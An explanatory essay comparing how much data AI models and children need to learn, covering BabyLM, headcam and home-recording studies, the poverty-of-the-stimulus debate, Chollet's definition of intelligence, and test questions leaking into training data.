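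| All the visual cues masked together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people died 40 times on average, up from about three, and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing. So much of people's speed at a new game comes from already knowing what keys, ladders and spikes are for.

People still learned much faster than a program when confusing graphics made that knowledge less useful. Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that learns by trial and error, on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. The program took about 4 million actions whether or not the graphics made sense. People took 3,000 actions with normal graphics and 6,500 with the confusing ones, so their advantage fell from about 1,300 times to about 600. Masking every cue might have slowed them more, but even with the elevenfold slowdown seen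 in the full game, they would have needed over 100 times fewer actions than the program. They also kept some useful knowledge throughout, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

That program dates from 2017, and later ones learn much faster. Knoche cites EfficientZero V2, from 2024, which had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beat the human score on 15 of them. It builds an internal model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. It still failed badly at some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 in *Private Eye*, where people score around 70,000.

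Byrnes was not persuaded that such results eliminate the gap. He compared them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games by playing tens of millions of games against itself. If a later program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest in its own simulation, Byrnes would still want to count all of them. A person who replays a game in her head uses time she could spend taking in something new, so her imagined practice is limited in a way that a computer's is not.

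Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving company's entire training data. But he argued that no existing program could learn to drive in 30 hours, even with a childhood's worth of preparation. Suppose a general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive with 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argued that somebody would have done this already if it worked, because it would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have done.

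Knoche replied that the resulting model might be too big for a car's computer. He gave about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. He also conceded that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how a program should build and use a model of the world as it goes along.

That concession brings Knoche closer to Patel than the title of his essay suggests, since both think that people learn in ways current language models don't. Knoche expects a combination of known techniques to make up most of the difference, while Patel sees no sign that today's methods are on course to do so. Byrnes also thinks the brain works quite differently from a very large language model. The best evidence for Knoche's view comes from games, where researchers can keep players from using what they already know. No similar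 test exists for language, because researchers can't make an adult forget what words are and learn them again.

### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can also learn without any further training. If the prompt, the text a user gives the model, contains one example of an invented notation, the model will often use the notation correctly in its answer. Knoche says a model can also often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once. None of the model's parameters change. The example affects the model's calculations on the rest of the text, and unless it is saved somehow, what the model learned is lost when the next conversation begins.

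This is a fairer comparison with an adult who learns a notation from one example, because both draw on a great deal of earlier learning. A model that needed trillions of tokens in training can still learn some things quickly afterwards. This weakens Patel's claim that pretrained models need vast amounts of data for each new skill, at least for skills simple enough to explain in a prompt.

A model's ability to learn an invented notation does not show that it became so adaptable from as little language as a person did. Frank noted in 2023 that this kind of learning seemed to appear only in models trained on very large amounts of text, while children can do it after hearing a few million words. The notation may also resemble many that the model has already seen, which would leave it with less to learn than the experimenter thinks.

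Language models seem to need more than a prompt to learn harder ideas. Forethought considers learning within a prompt much more sample-efficient than training from scratch but says it still has "some pretty big weaknesses". Its example is the transformer, the design behind most language models. Today's models understand transformers well because they have trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use them, whereas the researchers who took up the idea in 2017 had little more than the original paper.

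## What does a model learn from as much language as a child hears?

Researchers can remove the data gap by training a model on about as many words as a child hears and then testing what it has learned. If the model succeeds, this shows that a human amount of text can be enough to learn what was tested, but a failure could be due to the text, the model's design or the way it was trained.

Small models also allow experiments that nobody could do with a child. A researcher can train the same network on the conversations of two different families, or on the same sentences in a different order, and compare the results. Frank calls this approach "controlled rearing".

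### The BabyLM Challenge

The best-known effort of this kind is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. In its Strict track, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a 12-year-old has taken in. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million. The organisers supply text that is, by word count, about 29% transcribed talk with children, 26% children's stories, 20% film subtitles, 15% Wikipedia articles in simple English and 9% conversation between adults (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Entrants can use other text instead, and they can choose the network's design and the amount of computing.

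The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the drawer are lost" and "The keys to the drawer is lost". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A second test, EWoK, uses similar pairs to check basic knowledge of the world. A third group of tests checks understanding of short texts, and entrants first train their models further on examples of the task. The organisers announce some tests only two weeks before the deadline, to stop entrants from tuning their models to them.

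The BabyLM organisers considered replacing the extra training with questions in a prompt but concluded that models trained on so little data can't reliably learn from a prompt. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times as much language as a 12-year-old has taken in. So researchers can't test a BabyLM model just by prompting it with law exam questions, as they did with GPT-4.

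### How much grammar the models learn

Some language models, such as Google's BERT, fill in hidden words using the text on both sides rather than predicting the next word. Researchers at the University of Oslo adapted BERT for small amounts of data and called the result LTG-BERT. A variant of it won the first BabyLM round in 2023. The Oslo group won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which learns from both kinds of prediction. It outputs its prediction for a hidden word one position early, where a next-word predictor would, so one network can do both jobs.

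*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects the scores of GPT-BERT and other small models and compares them with the answers of 20 paid volunteers, who each judged 335 of the BLiMP pairs.

| Who took the test | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a next-word predictor | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
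| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| People, judged one by one | | about 90% |
| People, with their answers combined | | 96% |

The best model performs close to the level of a typical volunteer, though it makes three to four times as many errors as the volunteers do as a group. Most of what it learned came from the first 10 million words. Charpentier and colleagues also found that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A general-purpose network can evidently learn a lot of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

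BLiMP mostly covers constructions that appear in any large sample of English. Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar from speech alone. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A learner who moves the first auxiliary verb instead gets "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" On a test of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

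Those scores are for GPT-2, which trails GPT-BERT by 11 points on BLiMP, so a better design might improve results on the hard cases too. But Bazin and colleagues point out that BERT-style models are a strange choice for studying children. People hear words in order and learn to produce sentences, while a model trained only to fill in missing words can't generate text in the ordinary way.

### How often the models reread the text

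A model limited to 100 million words of text can still read them many times. The first two rounds set no limit on repetition, and the organisers noticed in 2024 that models trained for longer did better. Since 2025 they have capped the total number of words a model processes, counting repeats, at 1 billion in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, which normally allows ten passes over the text. GPT-BERT's 86% result is from before the cap was introduced.

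The organisers then retrained GPT-BERT for ten passes over the training data as a baseline for the 2025 round. In the Strict track, no new entry beat it. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tests, against 58.4 for the winning entry. GPT-BERT's success therefore doesn't depend entirely on making more than ten passes.

Even ten passes over the training text may be too many. The organisers originally justified repetition by saying that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no evidence for this, and that a child hears each sentence once. Both points seem fair, but the problem is limited. Ten passes over 100 million words come to a billion words, ten times what a 12-year-old has taken in. Llama 3 processed about 11,000 times that billion.

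The kind of text may be a bigger concern. For its 2024 entry, the Oslo group mixed equal parts of the official text, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model. Only about 19% of the mixture was transcribed speech. The larger model had learned from far more text than any child hears. A smaller model trained on its output gets some of that benefit from fewer words, and the word count leaves out the text the larger model learned from.

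### Does it help to teach a model like a child?

Children hear simpler sentences first, see what people are talking about, and get responses when they speak. BabyLM entrants have tried all three.

The most popular idea has been to put easy text before hard text. Entrants measured difficulty by sentence length, range of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, but no ordering chosen in advance helped consistently. Adjusting the training to the model's progress has worked better. One 2025 winner more often hid the words that the model was worst at predicting, which gave it more training on them.

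Images have helped even less. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in the image track beat the organisers' baselines. This may be partly because the competition supplied pictures as ready-made numerical summaries, which a paper at the 2025 workshop argued held the models back. The track also attracted few teams, with just one entry in 2025.

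The 2025 round added an interaction track, in which a larger model could teach the small one. In the winning entry, the small model wrote story endings and learned from the grades a Llama model gave them for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54.4 on the language tests, just ahead of the track's baseline at 54.1 but far behind GPT-BERT's 63.0. No interactive entry outperformed the models in the Strict track.

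These results show that adding a feature of children's learning to current methods doesn't by itself make a model learn from less language. They don't refute the idea that conversation helps children, because grading a story is a poor imitation of a parent who notices what a toddler is looking at and names it.

Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They argue that if models learned as children do, such a large change in the input should matter. This is reasonable, but the basic grammar that BLiMP tests may be equally easy to learn from either source.

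The 2025 organisers also began to measure how closely models resemble people. One test checks whether people read more slowly at words to which a model assigns low probability, and another checks whether models and children learn words in a similar order. In the Strict-Small track, the winner on language tasks scored 8.4 for human-likeness, compared with 31.5 for the most human-like model. In the other tracks, models that did better on language tasks also tended to be more human-like.

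The 2026 round kept the cap on repetition and let entrants use images or a teacher model within the ordinary tracks. It also added a track for models trained on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, the hidden test was Global PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense.

### Training on families' conversations

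BabyLM's official text includes books, films and encyclopedia articles. In *Baby Scale*, Steven Feng, Alvin Tan and Michael Frank used only speech that young children had heard or produced. The transcripts came from 20 English-speaking families whose children sometimes wore head cameras between the ages of six months and three years. They contained 2.8 million tokens in total, ranging from about 1,000 to about 725,000 per family.

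The researchers trained separate models on each family, on mixtures of families and on the whole collection. They used two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT and repeated every training run five times from different random starting points. They also removed any test question containing a word that didn't appear in the transcripts. The larger GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had these average scores:

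| Training text | Tokens | Grammar pairs | Similarity of words | Properties of things | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The similarity column gives the correlation between the model's judgments and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the other columns, guessing scores 50%. More data clearly helped with grammar, helped a little with word meanings, and didn't help with world knowledge. The larger GPT-BERT showed the same pattern.

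For comparison, the researchers trained models on 10 million to 200 million tokens of GPT-4-generated dialogue between children and adults. Scores on all four tests rose steadily with the amount of data. Feng, Tan and Frank suggest that the generated dialogues are richer and more varied than real family talk. They may be right, but the steeper improvement could also partly reflect the larger amounts of text, since the largest set of real transcripts was less than a third the size of the smallest generated set. The generated dialogues also reflect GPT-4's knowledge of the world.

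The real transcripts from all 20 families together contain fewer than 3.6 million words, the number a child hears by her third birthday in even the quietest home that Frank describes. A score at chance therefore doesn't show that a childhood of conversation contains too little information about the world.

BabyLM models train on more text and still do poorly. The 2025 entries, trained on up to 100 million words, stayed below 60% on EWoK throughout training, where guessing scores 50%. Another group at the 2025 workshop tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving too little information. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. Neither result is evidence about multi-step reasoning, which the BabyLM tests hardly measure.

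Some families' transcripts produced better models than others of similar length. But the scores also moved by two or three points when the researchers changed only the random starting point, so part of this variation is noise. To explain the rest, they measured 175 features of each set of transcripts. The best predictors included how strongly neighbouring words go together, how varied the sentence patterns are and how much the caregiver and child say. With 175 features and only 25 sets of training text, some of these links could easily be coincidences.

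The researchers also checked whether the models could predict when children learn particular words. Parents had filled in a vocabulary checklist about every three months, which gave an estimated age of learning for each word. The probabilities the models gave to words were related to those ages. But children tend to learn common words early, and none of the models predicted the ages better than a simple count of how often each word occurs.

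### Learning from what a child sees

A transcript leaves out what the child was looking at. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on video from a camera worn by one child, Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings covered only about 1% of his waking life, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. They contained about 250,000 words, counting repeats.

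Vong's network learned by adjusting its internal codes so that the codes for a video frame and the words spoken at that moment became more alike, while the codes for frames and words from different moments became less alike. It had no built-in knowledge of language. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024) reported that the trained model could match words to objects more often than not. So at least some words and their objects occur together often enough in a small part of a child's life for a simple network to connect them.

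In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a larger scale, with 863 hours of head-camera video from many children. They measured how well the words fit the pictures by comparing each utterance with the frame shown at the time and with a random frame. A score of 0 means that the right frame fits no better than a random one. Parents often talk about things the child is not looking at, and the infant videos scored 0.012, compared with 0.916 for a collection of captioned photographs.

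The researchers trained two kinds of model on each collection, keeping the amount of data similar, and tested them on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. The models had to match words or sentences to pictures, and guessing would score 50%. The two kinds of model scored 50.5% and 53.6% after training on infant video, compared with 61.9% and 66.5% after training on captioned photographs.

Poor matching between words and pictures clearly hurts learning, but it may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers swapped three-quarters of the captions between photographs, the better model still scored 61.2%. The remaining correct captions seem to have been enough to learn from.

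Vong's more encouraging result came from one-fourteenth as much video. The tests may explain part of the difference, since Lin and colleagues tested rare words and used cartoon pictures as well as realistic ones. They also note that it is still unclear how general the learning in Vong's model was.

Adding the pictures didn't improve the models' language either. A BERT model trained on the transcripts of the infant videos averaged 72.4% on tests of grammar and word meaning, and 71.4% after further training with the pictures. This is consistent with BabyLM's results with images. Children may still benefit from sight because, unlike the models in these experiments, they can follow a parent's gaze, connect a word with something they saw a moment ago, or pick up the object.

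### The first thousand days

Head cameras capture only scattered hours of a child's life. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of a study that *Science* published in November, draws on much fuller recordings. Cameras and microphones in 15 American homes recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for most of the children's first thousand days. The researchers have so far modelled eight of the children, whose transcripts contain 6 million to 27 million words each.

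The researchers trained a separate model for each child, with no earlier training on English, using the speech from that child's home in its original order. One part of the model learned to sort the sound into 512 types of unit, each lasting a fiftieth of a second, and another part learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times.

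The models learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds tested, mostly within 12 to 15 simulated months. They then learned thousands of words. On a standard checklist of 649 early words, their progress closely followed the children's. On average, a model reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the child it was paired with.

That close match in timing is largely built in, because the researchers used each child's progress to set up her model. They chose the model's rate of learning partly from the age at which the child understood 50 words, and timed a later increase to the age at which she knew about half the checklist. The models and children also tended to learn nouns in a similar order, which is better evidence, although word frequency alone might explain some of that agreement.

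The models also needed a lot of repetition. After each simulated day, a model went over about a day's worth of earlier speech, mostly from recent days, another 24 to 39 times. With only one to five exposures in total, the model of a child the researchers call Coral struggled to learn words at all. Coral heard roughly 10 million words a year, so 25 exposures to a year's speech amount to 250 million words. The researchers compare this repetition to the way sleep strengthens memories. The preprint cites evidence that sleep helps infants retain new words, but not that their brains go over a day's speech dozens of times.

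The amount of recorded speech mattered too. With all the available speech, Coral's model learned nearly the whole checklist by 24 months. With 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many words, with 30% only 80, and with 10% none. This is another reason to be cautious about the low scores of models trained on scattered head-camera recordings, which miss most of what the child heard.

The models learned from clear synthetic speech rather than the families' actual voices. Software transcribed the recordings and read the transcripts aloud, without background noise or people talking over each other. The study also didn't test grammar or meaning. A model that has learned "dog" in this sense can only predict how the word will sound, and can't point to a dog as a child who knows the word can.

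## Which conclusions does the difference in data rule out?

Even if a developer could prove that no question on a test, in any wording, had been in its model's training data, the model would still have read about 100,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard and read. This difference weakens claims about how people learn more than it weakens claims that a model has an ability, and it has the least effect on claims that a model does a particular job well.

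### The stimulus-poverty argument

In the twentieth century the linguist Noam Chomsky revived an old debate about whether people are born with knowledge of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language*, he argued that adults master a system too complex and subtle to learn solely from the language they heard as children, so part of what they know must be inborn. Linguists call this the stimulus-poverty argument.

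The standard example is the rule for turning sentences like "The boy who is smiling can swim" into questions. A child who hears only simple questions such as "Can the boy swim?" could conclude either that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front or that the main clause's auxiliary does. Fewer than one in a thousand of the sentences adults say to children show which rule is right. Yet children consistently follow the main-clause rule from about the age of four and a half.

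*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lays out the argument in steps. A learner has to choose between many possible rules, and the language she hears is too sparse and ambiguous to eliminate the wrong ones. Children choose correctly anyway, though a general-purpose learner would have no reason to prefer the right rule. The conclusion is that children must be born with a bias specific to language.

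It is hard to judge how much evidence is too little to learn a grammatical rule. By the age of five, a child may have heard 30 million words, or 5 million sentences of six words each. If one sentence in a thousand were helpful, that would be 5,000 useful examples. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, call this difficulty a weakness of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument and note that neural networks seem to offer a way around it. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the rule from the same input as a child, that input is enough for a general-purpose learner.

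Even if a model succeeds, children might still be born knowing the rule. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, point out that a child born with useful knowledge has an advantage over one who must learn it, so evolution could favour inborn knowledge of something learnable. The model's success would only remove one reason for thinking the knowledge has to be inborn.

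### What a fair test requires

Warstadt and Bowman propose removing something thought necessary for learning and testing whether a model succeeds without it. To find out whether learners need to hear sentences with three nested clauses, for example, a researcher could delete all such sentences from the training text and test the model on them. If the model passes, and has no important advantage over a child, children probably don't need to hear those sentences either.

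A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may have been missing something else that children have, such as conversation or the intonation of speech. Researchers can easily remove a model's advantages, such as its huge quantity of text, but can't easily provide the experiences a child has. Warstadt and Bowman therefore expect the most useful evidence to come from models that succeed after being deliberately deprived of such advantages.

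Wilcox and colleagues apply the same condition to the amount of data. They argue that, at a minimum, a model should see no more examples of the tested construction than a child typically hears. They are less strict about other differences, such as models receiving text already divided into words, which they don't think helps enough with grammar to invalidate a test.

Large commercial models fail this condition by a wide margin. If a construction is equally common in Llama 3's training text and in what a child hears, the model has seen it about 100,000 times for every time a 12-year-old has heard it. Wilcox and colleagues add that text collected from the web probably includes linguistics textbooks and articles that discuss these constructions and give the key examples. Even if a developer removed every test sentence, a model could still have read an explanation of the rule, something toddlers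 have not done.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of scale. One of its tests uses a rule that English speakers follow without noticing. We can say "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" Children hear almost nothing that would teach them this. An earlier count cited in the study found 13 questions of the first kind in 11,308 utterances to children, and none of the second. But it also found only two questions of any kind that asked about something inside a clause beginning with "that", so the absence of the second kind gives a child little evidence that it is ungrammatical.

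Ziv and colleagues tested eight models, whose training text ranged from the equivalent of ten months of a child's language input to about 820,000 years. A model passed an item if it gave the grammatical continuation any higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Only the largest model, a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, usually passed. The others, including GPT-2, which had the equivalent of 730 years of input, usually gave the ungrammatical continuation the higher probability. The pattern was the same for two other rare constructions.

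Ziv and colleagues conclude that these models don't support the idea that children could learn such rules without strong linguistic biases. This seems right, but the models' failures are only weak evidence that children need such biases. The test also compares the probabilities of different words, so the result can depend on word frequency as well as grammar.

*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a larger model, was nearly perfect in English on one of the constructions that the smaller models failed on. In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", for example, "who" is the missing object of both "talking to" and "annoy". GPT-4's success shows that a model can learn to judge such sentences, but not that a child could learn to do so from the number of examples a child hears.

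### Do language models refute Chomsky?

*Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) makes the best-known case for the claim in its title. Some linguists had claimed to prove that nobody could learn grammar without inborn constraints, and Piantadosi's own undergraduate textbook printed such a proof. He argues that language models have few such constraints, yet learn almost all the phenomena that linguists considered important. When he asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, it correctly moved the second "is" to the front.

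Piantadosi has a strong case against the claim that learning grammar from text is impossible in principle. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) agrees that modern models plausibly undermine that claim. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes it from a weaker claim, that children hear too little language to learn grammar without inborn knowledge. ChatGPT's accordion question can't refute the weaker claim, because ChatGPT learned from far more language than a child hears.

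In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to Piantadosi's essay, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) first object that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do. They argue that this ability to learn from so little data is what needs explaining.

Piantadosi answers that nobody has shown that models need so much data to learn *grammar*. Companies use all the text they can find because it helps with reasoning and conversation. He suspects that models use most of it to learn meaning, which children can also learn from the world around them. Models trained on a child-scale 100 million words learn much common English grammar while knowing very little about the world. This partly supports him, but the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends on rarer constructions.

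Kodner and colleagues also ask whether any bias that engineers add to make networks learn better would be Chomsky's "Universal Grammar" under another name. Piantadosi replies that a bias would have to be specific to language to count as Universal Grammar. He is right to insist on this, because both sides accept that children are born with some way of learning but disagree about whether part of it is specific to grammar.

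Some of the criticism has come from linguists sympathetic to Chomsky's tradition. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, calls Piantadosi's attack ruthless but deserved, and accepts that there is evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. He wants generative linguistics to reform so it can regain a central role in the study of language.

Yang and colleagues tested the weaker claim more directly. They trained small models on sets of 10 million to 100 million words. The smaller sets were mostly transcribed speech. For the sets of up to 50 million words, they also made versions without the sentences that directly show which rule is right. They tested the models on four rules, using pairs of sentences scored as in BLiMP, so guessing would score 50%.

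| Rule, with a sentence that breaks it | Age at which children follow it | 10 million words, examples removed | 50 million words, examples removed | 100 million words | GPT-2, about 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a question can ask about: "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | from 3, for some limits | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Moving the right auxiliary: "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | about 4½ | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
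| Who "himself" can refer to: "The boy said the girl likes himself" | about 6 | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna": "Who do you wanna laugh?" | about 4 | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% |

The models learned something about all four rules even without direct examples, which is evidence against the idea that a learner needs inborn grammar to make any progress. Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference. But a model can do well on the "wanna" test without learning much grammar, because a much simpler program that only counts runs of up to five words scored 77% on it after 10 million words. The same program scored only 58% on the limits on questions, so the neural network's 68% there is stronger evidence that it learned some grammar.

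Children still seem to learn most of these rules from less language than models do, but an exact comparison isn't possible because researchers test the two differently. Yang and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving models extra help. They trained one on strings of nested symbols before training it on English, guided another with diagrams of sentence structure, and gave nearby words more weight early in a third model's training to imitate a young child's limited memory. These changes improved the models' general grammar but didn't consistently improve their scores on the four rules. So the experiment weakens the argument that learning these rules *requires* inborn grammar, but it doesn't explain how children learn them so quickly.

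In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, Bowers objects that even models trained on a child-scale number of words learn under conditions and with resources that poorly match a child's. Matching the number of words is necessary for a fair comparison, but it may not be enough.

### When a new problem is a familiar one

A model can have an ability without learning it as a child does, but the data gap still affects what we can infer from a correct answer. Suppose a certain type of logic puzzle appears once in every billion words of text. A 12-year-old who has taken in 100 million words has probably never seen one, while Llama 3, trained on about 11 trillion words, would have seen about 11,000. If both solve a newly written puzzle of this type, the child probably had to work out a method, while the model may have needed only to recognise a familiar one.

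The same test score also supports different conclusions about people with different amounts of practice. If a student has seen 50 worked examples and then solves 90% of a varied set of new problems, she must have learned something general, because 50 examples can't cover them all. If she has seen a million examples, most new problems will closely resemble one of them, so the same score is weaker evidence that she could solve a problem unlike any she has seen.

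In 2019 François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, proposed a definition of intelligence that takes this into account. He argued that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula takes each task and a chosen level of skill, and averages the following over many tasks:

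difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty increases as the test situations differ more from those the learner practised on. Prior knowledge is the relevant knowledge the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. A system that reaches the same skill with less of either gets a higher score.

The main difficulty is that the comparison depends almost entirely on a person's prior knowledge, which nobody can measure. Suppose a person needs 10 units of experience to learn a game, and a model that starts with no relevant knowledge needs 10,000. If the person started with 10 units of prior knowledge, for a total of 20, she is 500 times as efficient as the model. If evolution and everyday life gave her 5,000 units, she is only about twice as efficient.

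To address this, Chollet designed puzzles that need only basic knowledge shared by nearly everyone, such as that objects persist and can be counted, and stated what the puzzles assume. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't equalise the knowledge. Someone who has handled objects all her life may know much more about them than the puzzle's designer has listed. Players of Dubey and colleagues' video game kept the same kind of advantage after the cues were masked. A developer can also train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which gives it experience that most people don't have.

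Ability also has reasonable meanings other than Chollet's. Success on a large and varied set of new algebra problems can support the claim that a model can solve school algebra, whatever was in its training data. The data gap is a serious objection to the claim that the model is good at reasoning in general, because a high score may come from extensive experience with the kinds of reasoning on the test. For this broader claim, tasks with unfamiliar rules are much better evidence than more questions of the same kind.

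### Does it matter how the model learned?

Someone who needs a contract translated can reasonably ignore how much the translator has read. If a model translates contracts as accurately as a professional, the size of its training set doesn't make the translation worse. A larger one may even be a reason to trust the model more, since fewer contracts will contain something missing from its training data.

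This argument works well when the test resembles the job. A law firm can take a random sample of its own recent contracts, have professionals check the model's translations, and use the error rate to predict how well the model will translate next month's contracts. The firm doesn't need a theory of what the model understands, but the prediction depends on next month's contracts being similar to the sample.

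Say the model gets 98% of routine clauses right but only 60% of unusual ones. If 5% of the clauses in the test are unusual, its score is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%.

If the firm then takes on work in which 40% of the clauses are unusual, accuracy falls to

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 60% = 82.8%.

The original score was correct, but it mostly measured performance on routine clauses. A human translator may also do worse on unusual clauses, but the firm has a fair idea of what people with her training find difficult and can ask what she has worked on before. Without access to the model's training data, the firm has to guess which clauses will be unusual for the model.

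The total amount of training data is a poor guide to how well a model will handle a particular kind of language. GPT-2 scored 44% on "wanna" (bottom row of the table above), while a model with the same basic design and only 100 million words of training text scored 92%. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned mostly from written text, where "wanna" is rare. Its training data included far more English overall, but perhaps too little of the kind it needed. A buyer who tests a model on the work it will actually do can therefore ignore how it learned, but has good reason to ask about its training data if that work is likely to change.

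### One result and three claims

Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored over 90% on each type of sentence in their collection, including three types of question with a nested clause. These range from "Will the man who did read the book leave?" to the harder "Can the man the boy did see explain?"

The result supports the claim that GPT-5.4 reliably distinguishes correct questions of these types from incorrect ones. To say that it matches people, we would also need people's scores on the same sentence pairs. The studies of children used other methods, so the age at which children succeed can't serve as a human baseline.

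The result also supports the claim that GPT-5.4 can recognise well-formed English questions, provided the test sentences hadn't leaked into its training data. The researchers generated 500 pairs of each type from templates, and the model did well with several kinds of nested clause. It doesn't matter for this claim that GPT-5.4 may have read millions of such questions. But its score doesn't show that it could quickly learn a different rule for forming questions in an invented language. That would need a separate test, with people learning the same language for comparison.

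GPT-5.4's score does very little to explain how children learn the rule, because the model was trained on far more examples than a child gets and probably on descriptions of the rule as well. The small model trained on 100 million words is a better comparison, but it scored 52%, no better than guessing, while the program that counts short runs of words scored 57% or 58% on the same text. The small model's failure doesn't show that children are born with the rule, because its training included no conversation and no visual input. If it had scored 90%, that would have been better evidence of how children might learn the rule than GPT-5.4's more impressive performance is.

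## How do test questions get into training data, and how far do they raise scores?

Researchers usually post a benchmark's questions and answers online so that others can run the test and check the results. Programs that collect training text from the web can then pick them up. Developers try to filter test questions out, but some get through, often in forms that the filters don't recognise.

### Copies of the test

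In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few recent models whose developers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had filtered its data to remove test questions, and it reported results on ZebraLogic. The team has since fixed the error.

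Some tests are made from text that was already public. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes automated tests it can't see. The human programmers' fixes are on the web, in code that many AI developers use for training.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini recited parts of the bug report and the exact change to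 the program.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One of them required a new option called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, a popular tool for building websites, had added this option around version 4.1.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many they had seen or how many points they gained. The Django example is less clear-cut than the others, because release notes are ordinary documentation and an experienced Django programmer might remember the option too.

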